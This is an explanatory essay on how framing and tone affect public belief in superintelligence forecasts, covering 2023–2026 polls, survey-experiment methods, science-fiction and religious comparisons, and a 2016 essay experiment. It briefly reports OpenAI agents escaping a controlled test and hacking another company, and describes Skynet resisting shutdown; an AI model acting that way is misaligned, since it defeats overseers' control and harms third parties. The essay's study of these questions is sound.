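# Public communication about AI risk: how framing, imagery and tone affect belief in forecasts of superintelligence

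## What counts as taking a forecast of superintelligence seriously?

Public communication about AI risk consists of the books, articles, films, speeches and pictures that researchers, companies, campaigners and journalists use to tell the public about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns machines that do not exist yet. *Superintelligence* usually means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including physics, running a company and persuasion. Some forecasters expect such machines to help build their own successors faster. They use *Singularity* for the point after which machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange to predict. Forecasts of either can be optimistic, but the warnings concern *existential risk*, meaning human extinction or any other permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future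 in which people survive but never again decide anything important.

Anyone who writes about superintelligence has to choose a frame and a tone. *Framing* is the choice of which aspect of a subject to emphasize. A writer could lead with extinction, lost jobs or the diseases superintelligence might cure. *Tone* is the attitude the text conveys, which may be alarmed, hopeful, joking, formal or certain. Writers can choose the two independently, for example by joking about extinction.

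Researchers would like to know whether these choices affect how seriously readers take the forecast, and the first difficulty is the word "seriously". Studies measure at least six different things under that heading:

1. Awareness: the person has heard of the risk.
2. Risk perception: how likely, or how severe, the person judges the danger to be.
3. Message credibility: how believable the person finds the text, apart from how worried it makes them.
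4. Concern: how much the danger troubles the person.
5. Salience: how high the issue ranks among those the person considers important.
6. Support and action: whether the person favours a policy, or signs, gives, votes or campaigns for one.

People can have almost any combination of these responses. One reader may find an article careful and well sourced but still think extinction unlikely. Another may think extinction quite likely but go months without thinking about it. Many people will also support a law against a danger they consider remote, much as they buy fire insurance.

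A journalist could have used one 2023 poll to report that half of US adults took the danger of AI seriously, or a fifth of them, or one in 25, depending on the question chosen. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put all the questions to the same 2,444 US adults in April of that year and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 67% thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. Far fewer, 22%, thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought so for the next ten years. Only 4% picked AI from a list as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war, and 72% worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. Yet 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, while 25% opposed it.

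### Who has heard of the risk

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of such risks, has repeatedly asked US adults to list, from most to least probable, three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts respondents as aware if they write AI or something close to it, such as "robots" or "computers", but not "technology". The open-ended question doesn't mention AI, so respondents can't get the idea from it.

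The share of survey participants aware of existential risk from AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The newest figure, from after the summer of 2026, is 34%, reported in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory recruits 300 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It calls its method rough, says some participants do not take the questions seriously, and doubts that the 34% means much by itself.

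The trend is more reliable than the level, but it is still uncertain. If every wave had 300 respondents, the 34% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The ten-point rise since December 2025 has a margin of roughly seven points, so some real increase is likely. The three-point change between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be noise. The Observatory also suggests, in a claim it labels more speculative, that awareness is now rising faster than in the previous two years, but five waves of this size are too few to tell.

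The Observatory's question also measures more than whether people are "aware" of the risk. Someone who has read a dozen articles about rogue AI and thinks them all silly will list nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, and the Observatory will count that person as unaware. The figure therefore depends on whether people have heard of the risk, whether they think it among the likeliest, and whether it comes to mind at all. It is surely too low as a measure of how many have heard of the risk. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, completed on 20 September 2026, in which 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That is twice the Observatory's share, though following that news isn't quite the same as knowing about extinction forecasts.

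Readers have drawn opposite lessons from the series. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* argued that if awareness was the goal, campaigners had just about reached it, since a quarter of the public named AI among their top three. Otto, who posted the same result on another forum, thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. He also concluded that an appreciable minority of the public is *concerned*, but the answers don't show this, because people can list an event as probable without being troubled by it.

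Prompting greatly changes survey results. In July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Three months earlier, only 12% of the Observatory's respondents had thought of AI unprompted. Public opinion probably did not change that much in three months. Agreeing with a ready-made statement takes no effort and doesn't require people to give up another priority, so the 70% measures support and is weak evidence of salience, even though the statement used the word "priority".

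### The other measures in the autumn of 2026

Most of the current polls were taken during a few weeks when the dangers of AI were getting heavy news coverage. Over the summer, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears that AI might wipe out humanity, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development.

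Between 13 and 15 September, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults for POLITICO how likely AI is to destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% believed that it almost certainly will, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total of 63% is nearly three times the 22% that Rethink Priorities found in 2023. Belief has probably risen since then, but these polls can't show by how much, because they used different deadlines and answer scales. Those differences alone moved the 2023 figure from 9% to 22% to 44%, the last from a YouGov poll in the same month as the Rethink Priorities survey, which set no deadline and counted everyone who called extinction very or somewhat likely.

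Survey dates, as well as wording, can mislead readers who compare results. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026), published in March 2026, described a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano in which most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported the POLITICO poll six months later. Guingrich and Graziano had recruited their 402 participants in June 2023, more than three years before POLITICO's fieldwork, and had asked about worry, whereas POLITICO asked about the size of a risk. Readers who see only the headlines could mistake these differences for a collapse of confidence within half a year.

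Credibility is the hardest of the six to find in an opinion poll, because it concerns a particular text and pollsters seldom show respondents one. The closest available measure is trust in the people who issue some of the warnings. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 24% of Americans had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74% had little or none. It isn't clear how this distrust affects the credibility of their warnings. A distrustful reader may dismiss an executive's warning as a sales tactic, or may reason that someone who warns against their own product must be sincere.

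Quinnipiac found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When YouGov asked a similar question in 2023, about AI ending the human race, the figures were 18% and 28%. As Rethink Priorities noted at the time, answers to "how concerned are you?" may reflect how probable people think the outcome is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. Rethink Priorities tried to isolate anxiety by asking about worry in daily life, and fewer than one in ten people reported worrying a lot.

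People who are concerned about AI are also concerned about different things. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reports the same order. Concern about losing one's own job is less common but rising. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. A general question about "concern over AI" combines all these worries, so the total should not be used as a measure of concern about superintelligence.

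Very few people name technology as the country's most important problem, which is one measure of its salience. The polling company Gallup asks a random telephone sample of about 1,200 adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list and accept more than one answer. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a table that runs to October 2026, "advancement of computers/technology" is at 1%, compared with 26% for the government and 17% for the cost of living. In the detailed results for July, it was below half a percent (Gallup, 2026). The gap is smaller when people rate several worries side by side. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of 5,062 adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, while 74% were very concerned about petrol and energy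 prices.

The 73% could have answered sincerely despite Gallup's 1%, because Gallup asks about problems facing the country *today*. Someone who gives AI a one-in-five chance of killing everybody in 2045 can truthfully answer "inflation". The environment, pollution and climate change together also reached just 1% in July, although Americans do have views on the climate. But low salience can still affect policy. According to research cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), elites and institutions largely determine the outcome when an issue is not prominent in the public mind, and a popular mandate counts for less. If so, a large majority that rarely thinks about AI gives politicians little reason to act.

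Support for AI policy is broad but falls as the policy gets stricter. Quinnipiac found that 86% support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% hold that view, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 55% called slowing down a good thing and 13% a bad one. POLITICO found that 48% favored a pause and 31% favored continuing. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Much of the support for a pause may therefore come from people who would choose a milder policy if the pollster offered one.

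All of this concerns only what people say. When CBS News (2026) asked voters in the November 2026 midterm elections to choose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

### How a survey experiment works, and how it fails

Polls measure what people think at one moment, so they cannot show whether a different text would have changed it, and comparing two polls with different wording is a poor way to find out. In 2023, YouGov found 58% to 61% support for an AI pause across three versions of its question. Rethink Priorities found 51% after it toned down the mention of prominent signatories and added the opposing view, and it thought this more neutral wording might explain the gap. It might, but one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still got 60% support, and the two polls used different samples.

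A survey experiment removes that ambiguity. Researchers recruit people, usually online, and randomly assign each person to one version of a text or picture. One group might read a warning about extinction, a second group a warning about unemployment, and a control group something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and earlier opinions, apart from chance differences. The estimated effect of a text is the average answer in the group that read it minus the average in the group that did not. If that difference is larger than chance would readily produce, the researchers can attribute it to the text.

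Chance alone can produce sizable differences between groups in an experiment. With 500 people in each group and a yes-or-no question that splits them about evenly, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about plus or minus six percentage points. A study needs around 4,400 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of three points. A small experiment that finds "no effect" of tone or imagery has often ruled out only a very large effect.

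More money can buy a larger sample, but respondents may still give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who has just read several paragraphs on how AI could kill everyone can guess the purpose of the next question. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because only the group that read the warning gets the hint. The risk is greater when a study asks people the same question before and after they read a text. Social pressure may also distort answers. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might understate their fear to avoid seeming unhinged, or overstate it to avoid seeming naive. To check, it asked respondents how many *other* Americans thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while only 9% said they thought so themselves. The gap is equally consistent with some people hiding their belief and with people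 overestimating how worried their neighbours are, and Rethink Priorities said its data could not distinguish between these explanations.

Self-selected samples are another weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Attendees answered identical questionnaires before and after the event on the probability of catastrophe, their confidence in their estimates and the priority the world should give the risk. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people, all of whom had chosen to attend and had stayed to fill in the second questionnaire. No control group heard a different talk. The results describe that audience, and we can't infer from them how people who would never have come might respond. Randomly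 assigning attendees to different talks would provide a proper comparison, but the sample would still be self-selected. Prolific samples have a milder version of this problem, since they consist of people who answer surveys for pay.

Effects may also fade. Researchers who measure a text's effect minutes after people read it can't tell whether the effect lasts unless they survey the same people again weeks later. A similar doubt applies to the September polls, because pollsters did the fieldwork within days of the resignation and the calls to slow down. Quinnipiac found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll, in a year when the Observatory's unprompted mentions rose by ten points. The two results are weak evidence because they come from different samples and questions, but it is plausible that a summer of alarming stories brought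 extinction to mind for many people without much changing their overall verdict on AI.

### Belief and accuracy

Even a perfect experiment would show only that a text changed people's beliefs, not whether it made them more accurate. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 5%, and readers start out at 2%. An article that raises their estimate to 6% brings them closer to the truth, while one that raises it to 40% persuades them far more but leaves them further from the truth than before. Nobody knows the true chance of extinction from AI, and respected forecasters disagree widely, so experimenters can't score readers' answers as right or wrong. Polls don't help either. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* says of the POLITICO result that majority opinion is not a good proxy for reality on such a question.

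Experimenters can test whether a way of writing helps readers tell well-supported claims from poorly supported ones. They can present one claim of each kind in the same style and compare how much belief in each rises. If a vivid picture or a confident tone raises belief in both equally, it persuades readers without informing them, and it would work just as well for a forecast that is wrong.

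## Why do many readers hear science fiction or religion in these forecasts?

Part of the resemblance comes from the texts themselves. Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word "Singularity", was a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. He wrote his best-known essay on the subject, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), for a NASA symposium. In it, he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

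Vinge argued that animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while humans adapt much faster because we can imagine the result of an action before trying it. A machine smarter than us would adapt faster still, and it could invent an even smarter machine. He credited this last step to I. J. Good, who had written about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He knew that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave a range, saying he would be surprised if smarter-than-human machines arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His own thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023, and the range has about four years left.

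Vinge's language made it easy for readers who were so inclined to treat his forecast as science fiction or religion. He wrote that the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye", imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and used a story by Greg Bear to show how fast change could come. He thought physical extinction was possible and perhaps not the scariest possibility. But he also hedged more than his reputation suggests, describing what we should expect to see if he was wrong: hardware improvement would slow in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and nothing would ever "wake up".

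Bill Joy was harder to dismiss as a novelist than Vinge, because he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, when *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000. Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might be able to make them. He wanted researchers to give up some lines of work. The tone was personal and troubled, and he quoted a long passage about dependence on machines before revealing that its author was the Unabomber. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had predicted how technology would advance without considering how laws, institutions and habits would respond. That objection doesn't depend on ridicule, and it also applies to Vinge.

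Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, presented a similar future as good news. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in 2045, with people living much longer along the way. He supported this with many charts of exponential progress. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen the historical milestones on one of these charts arbitrarily, which would make the acceleration partly a result of his selection. In 2009, a panel of AI researchers from the field's main scientific association reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and reported that it was sceptical "of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes this passage at length.

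Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave the idea its academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said that one of his aims was to draw attention to how important success in AI would be, arguably more important than anything in human history. The book consists mostly of definitions, distinctions and qualified arguments, and it received academic reviews, including a respectful one in the journal *Futures*, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). But the book's images reached more people than its qualifications did. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes Bostrom's comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb, and reports that he came to these ideas through transhumanism, which it calls a "quasi-utopian" movement.

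Some critics also read more into Bostrom's argument than he had written. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the computer scientist Ernest Davis had wrongly attributed to Bostrom the ideas that building a superintelligent machine is easy and that intelligence can bring "omnipotence". MIRI was defending an ally, but Bostrom's argument doesn't need omnipotence, since humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. Bostrom's drier style won him a more scholarly audience, but some readers still took him to be describing a godlike machine, so we have to look for reasons in the readers as well as in the prose.

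### "That's absurd"

The *absurdity heuristic* is the habit of judging a claim improbable because it sounds strange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, named it and accepts that it usually works, since most things that sound ridiculous are false and nobody has time to investigate them all. He thinks it goes wrong in three circumstances. The first is when we know a deeper rule that should overrule the surface impression. A balloon that falls upwards, for instance, seems absurd until you work out the weight of helium. The second is when we have abstract evidence, such as statistics, but can't bring ourselves to believe it over a vivid rule of thumb. The third is when we forecast decades ahead, because the ordinary look of the world changes over fifty years or so, which makes its present look a poor guide. In 1913, for example, Lee de Forest faced fraud charges over "absurd" statements,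 including his claim that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic.

Yudkowsky goes further and says that over the last few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call predictions absurd. Whether that is true depends partly on how confidently they dismissed the predictions. Suppose ten predictions sound absurd and one comes true. One way to score a forecaster is to multiply together the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, so that higher is better. Someone who gave every prediction a 10% chance scores 0.039, and someone who gave each a 1% chance scores 0.009. Both do better than someone who said "I don't know" and gave each 50%, who scores 0.001. But someone who gave each a 1-in-10,000 chance scores 0.0001, which is worse than saying "I don't know".

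The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody has a fair sample from which to replace it, because we remember the ridiculed ideas that worked and forget the rest. I therefore suspect no historical tally will settle the matter. The arithmetic supports only the narrower conclusion that strangeness can justify a low probability but can't by itself justify near-certainty that a forecast is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, which discusses Yudkowsky's list, gives the example of a man who hears about evolution and mistakenly stops at his first impression, that monkeys turning into humans is too absurd to think about.

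Films and novels supply many of those first impressions. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of reasoning from such stories "generalizing from fictional evidence". An author has to choose one sequence of events and can't write "I don't know", so even a thoughtful story is a poor forecast. Viewers know that a film is fiction, but they reason as if its events had happened somewhere and ask whether the future will be like them. A film can lead one person to fear AI and another to dismiss the danger because it sounds like fiction, though neither has learned anything about AI from it.

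The association with fiction is old and widespread enough to appear in research on AI. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI from thirty years of the *New York Times*. Their definition of the worry about losing control of AI used Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example. The share of AI articles with this worry more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. However, the link between AI and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, about when Vinge was writing. Fast and Horvitz measured that link across all AI articles, so it can't show whether the newspaper treated loss of control as fiction. The counts for loss of control are also small, with only 231 mentions in the whole period, and one worker's label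 was enough for a mention to count.

People who warn about AI usually deny that their forecasts resemble science fiction. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who writes as skluug thinks this is a mistake. In skluug's view, the serious argument is that we may build AI that is more powerful than us and may not share our goals, which is also the premise of *Terminator*. Skynet, the AI in the film, attacks when its operators try to shut it down, not out of hatred for people. Listeners who are told "it's nothing like the film" and then hear a description of machines killing everyone may conclude that the speaker is hiding something. That is plausible, but skluug has no data on how audiences react and disclaims any expertise.

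### The resemblance to religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found a common pattern: a flawed present world, a transformation soon to come, and purified new bodies for those who enter the next world. In the machine version, people leave their bodies by moving their minds into computers. Geraci also considered how such promises benefited the researchers, including by bringing them prestige and funding. His analysis concerns where the story gets its shape and appeal, so it could be right whether or not anyone builds the machines.

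Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, used the comparison with religion as a reason to disbelieve the forecasts. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk he gave that year, mainly criticizes Bostrom's book. Under the heading "Religion 2.0", he described a belief system in which atheists build their own God, an all-knowing and all-powerful machine that is either benevolent or the Devil. He wrote that believers must act now and that they need money. He also counted four ways in which superintelligence offers immortality, including medical nanotechnology and resurrection from other people's memories.

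The comparison has lasted for at least a decade. A science-fiction writer endorsed the talk in Boing Boing (2016) and called the idea of apocalyptic computers "evidence-free", so writing science fiction evidently doesn't make a person more receptive to these forecasts. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the same talk again. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan compared Yudkowsky's beliefs to belief in the resurrection of Jesus, saying that he finds both preposterous even though smart people hold them.

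The resemblance is a weak argument against the forecast. If a technology really could kill everyone or cure ageing, an accurate description of it would sound apocalyptic too. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) points out that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that we tell them apart by their arguments and results. Still, people have predicted the end of the world many times and have so far been wrong, so the resemblance should lower a reader's starting estimate. It is also a good reason to ask whether believers would ever admit a mistake. Vinge did better than most prophets on this point, because he gave a latest date for his prediction and said what failure would look like.

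The charge also fits some authors better than others. Kurzweil promised long life and abundance, which is close to salvation. Bostrom mainly warned that everyone might die, whether or not they believed the forecast, although he also wrote of a future with enough happiness to fill the oceans every second. The AI researcher François Chollet makes another version of the charge, that believers treat intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that this is how a human would look to a chimpanzee. The comparison shows that a difference in intelligence can look like magic to the less intelligent side, but not whether AI will open up a difference that large.

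### Judging an idea by the company it keeps

For his more interesting argument, which doesn't depend on religion, Cegłowski asks us to imagine visitors in strange robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. We talk to them for an hour and can't find a flaw in their case. If we take the *inside view*, we judge the case on its merits and should now believe in the UFO. On the *outside view*, we consider its form and setting, such as the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison. Cegłowski thinks we should trust the outside view and conclude that they are a cult, even if we can't rebut their case.

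This insult also contains an argument about how people come to believe things. Cegłowski says he is very easily persuaded, and that late-night radio programmes about UFOs used to leave him frightened on the drive home. He draws on Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and who found one crank history convincing, then its rebuttal, then the next crank history, although they contradicted one another. If false arguments convince you about as often as true ones, being convinced is weak evidence that an argument is true. Cegłowski then applies the outside view to superintelligence and points to billionaires who he says think they are Batman, to "grandiosity", and to Kurzweil, who "believes he will never die".

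MIRI replied that appearances are useful only until you have heard the arguments. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many people had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost. An insult works equally well against a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and a clown who says that it is 5, whereas a proof that the claim implies 0 = 1 works only against the second clown. Criticism of the believers therefore leaves Bostrom's premises where they were. Cegłowski had listed six of them:

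- thinking minds exist;
- they arise from ordinary physics;
- minds much smarter than ours are possible;
- computers can still get much smaller and faster;
- an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics;
- it would find it useful to improve itself, again and again.

None of these becomes less likely because a rich man in California believes it.

The reply is logically correct, but it assumes that the listener can tell a good argument from a bad one, which Cegłowski doubts. An expert who has checked the premises can ignore outward signs such as the robes, but someone who can't check them has to rely on those signs, so the outside view remains reasonable for that person. They should look at all the signs, though, and Cegłowski picked the odd ones. MIRI answered with its own list of respectable people who took the problem seriously, including Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Eric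 Horvitz and Bart Selman. The list is less decisive than it looks, because Horvitz and Selman had also chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. Yampolskiy, who has campaigned on AI risk for years, also uses outward signs, but against a sceptic, when he discounts the opinions of "web-developers" and cites Cegłowski's talk as the example.

Cegłowski also attacked the premises, with eleven arguments. One was that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, so a bodiless AI might be equally helpless with people. MIRI answered that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier. Cegłowski also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment. That was a fair complaint in 2016, and MIRI agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions was a huge problem. The complaint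 was out of date by June 2026, when Boing Boing repeated the line. The hack by OpenAI's escaped agents that summer is evidence about what software without a body can do, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is coming.

### Growth that people underestimate

Vinge and Kurzweil both thought readers would be slow to believe them because people expect change to be steady. A quantity that doubles every year goes from 1 to 1,024 in ten years. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first year and assumes it will keep growing by 1 a year would expect it to reach 11.

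Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate compound growth *exponential growth bias*, and the evidence for it is good, although it comes from outside AI. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue rapidly growing series of numbers, and their answers were far too low. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in 2020 that Americans underestimated how quickly coronavirus cases would grow, and that correcting the error increased support for social distancing. It is reasonable to expect the same difficulty with AI forecasts, but these experiments don't show how much of the public's doubt it explains, and some people may reject superintelligence for unrelated reasons, such as a belief that machines have no souls.

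The bias also can't show that a forecast is right. It describes how people misread exponential growth, and sceptics often dispute that the growth is exponential. Exponential growth in the physical world eventually slows, and in its early years a curve that will level off looks much like one that won't. A forecaster can make the opposite error and extend a curve past the point where it bends, as Vinge admitted he might be doing. Even if chips keep getting faster, a chip that is a thousand times faster doesn't obviously give you a mind that is a thousand times more intelligent. MIRI's claim that self-improvement could lead to doubling times closer to weeks than years needs evidence about AI research, which a chart of past computer speeds doesn't provide.

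### Who gains from the warning?

Other readers suspect that the forecasts are a sales pitch. In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. They suspected that the image of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price quotes this remark in his reply, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024).

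Many scholars share some of this suspicion. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 academics who study AI and its future. They all found the polarized stories about AI unhelpful, and in almost every case they blamed hype from the media, science-fiction writers or big technology companies competing for attention. They complained about promises of miracles as well as talk of takeover. Chubb and colleagues recorded these experts' opinions of the stories but did not measure how the stories affected anyone else.

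The suspicion doesn't help us decide whether to believe a warning or a denial, because money can explain almost any statement about AI. Yampolskiy uses conflicts of interest to explain why developers *deny* the risk, and compares them with tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe. A recent example is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, in which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the warnings. They published it on the website of their own AI company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

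If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, its warning gives readers no reason to change their minds either way. Many people instead treat a self-interested warning as a sign that the danger is invented, which doesn't follow. A car maker may advertise its airbags for profit, but crashes still kill people. The widespread distrust of AI executives that Quinnipiac found is a good reason to look for other sources. Academics without shares in an AI company are better ones, and so are employees who give up a well-paid job to speak, although neither group is free of ambition or a wish for attention.

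### How unlikely is unlikely enough to ignore?

Price himself objected to the *Nature* editorial on the grounds that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing one heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts try harder to avoid convicting the innocent than acquitting the guilty, so the prosecution carries the burden of proof. Price thinks that when the risk is extinction, the burden falls on whoever wants to ignore it.

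His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers estimated the real risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. He treats even that as a crude upper limit. A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 deaths on average.

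By that standard, even a very sceptical reader may not be entitled to ignore the subject. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who objects that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of ifs, any of which could fail. That is true and important. If Cegłowski's six premises each had an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance that all six were right would be about 1.6%. At 10% each, it would be one in a million, which is still ten times Price's limit. The premises are not independent and the percentages are made up, but the calculation shows how confident a sceptic must be to put the risk below Price's limit.

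Cegłowski had anticipated this sort of reasoning and despised it. "Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities," he said, are the hallmark of AI alarmism. Philosophers call the problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a scenario in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. Anyone can invent a bigger threat, so a rule of giving in to every such threat can't be right. Price accepts the point in general but says it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities AI researchers give are far from tiny. He also says we should rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm.

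This is a good answer to someone who says "it's unlikely, so forget it", but it is less convincing to someone who thinks the researchers' probabilities are guesswork, because Price needs those probabilities to tell the AI researcher from the mugger. He replies that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgement and that refusing to decide is also a decision. That seems right, but people can still disagree considerably about how much weight the judgement deserves.

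Price's rule is also more useful for deciding what to investigate than for deciding what to do. Emergency room doctors can accept false alarms because another test costs little. Research on AI safety also costs little compared with what it might prevent. Halting AI would cost far more, and people could die if it delayed a medical treatment, so the case for a halt needs stronger evidence than the case for a study. *Nature*'s editors worried that talk of doomsday takes attention from present harms. Price thinks we should deal with both and that early decisions about AI will limit later ones. He may be right, but he offers no evidence on whether talking about one draws the public's attention away from the other.

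### When dismissal is reasonable

Readers can reasonably give a strange claim a low probability and move on before hearing any argument, because their time is limited and most people who predict the end of the world are wrong. They can also reasonably reject a claim that contradicts a well-tested law, as patent examiners do with perpetual-motion machines. Forecasts of superintelligence don't contradict such a law. Cegłowski himself thought it easy to accept that the mind arises from ordinary physics.

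A listener can also refuse to act on an argument that they can't answer. If visitors in robes want your savings by Friday, you can keep your money without finding a flaw in their argument. The same goes for a mugger who chooses the size of his threat, doesn't explain how he would carry it out and has no informed person to back him up. Refusing is sensible in both cases, but it doesn't amount to saying that the argument is false.

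Flatly calling a claim false is much harder to justify when well-informed people disagree and have published their reasons. The claim's strangeness has already lowered the reader's first estimate, and it would be a mistake to count that strangeness again each time the subject comes up. A reader without time to study the premises can still say that they doubt the claim, that they don't know, and that somebody competent ought to be checking it.

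## Does an informal style persuade better than a formal one?

An academic style might make a forecast of superintelligence sound less like science fiction, while a chatty one might keep people reading long enough to follow the argument. Scott Alexander tested essays of both kinds on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2016. He had drafted an introduction to AI risk and wanted to check whether somebody else's was better before promoting his own, as he explained in *AI Persuasion Experiment*. His readers became slightly more worried about AI, and it made little difference which introduction they had read.

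### The 2016 essay experiment

Each reader got one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Birth dates have nothing to do with opinions about AI, so this works about as well as drawing lots. The essays were:

- *The AI Revolution*, a chatty piece with jokes and graphs, by Tim Urban of the website Wait But Why;
- Alexander's own draft, written as questions and answers;
- *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI*, by Lyle Cantor, which sounds like an academic paper;
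- *Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Cohen, which also has jokes and pictures;
- an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a computer simulation.

Carroll's essay doesn't discuss AI risk, so the people who read it served as the control group. Alexander removed the authors' names and put all five essays on his own site. Afterwards, 67% of readers had no idea who had written the essay they read, and about 10% were fairly sure. He had told people to stop if they got bored, but 70% said they finished and another 22% said they read at least half.

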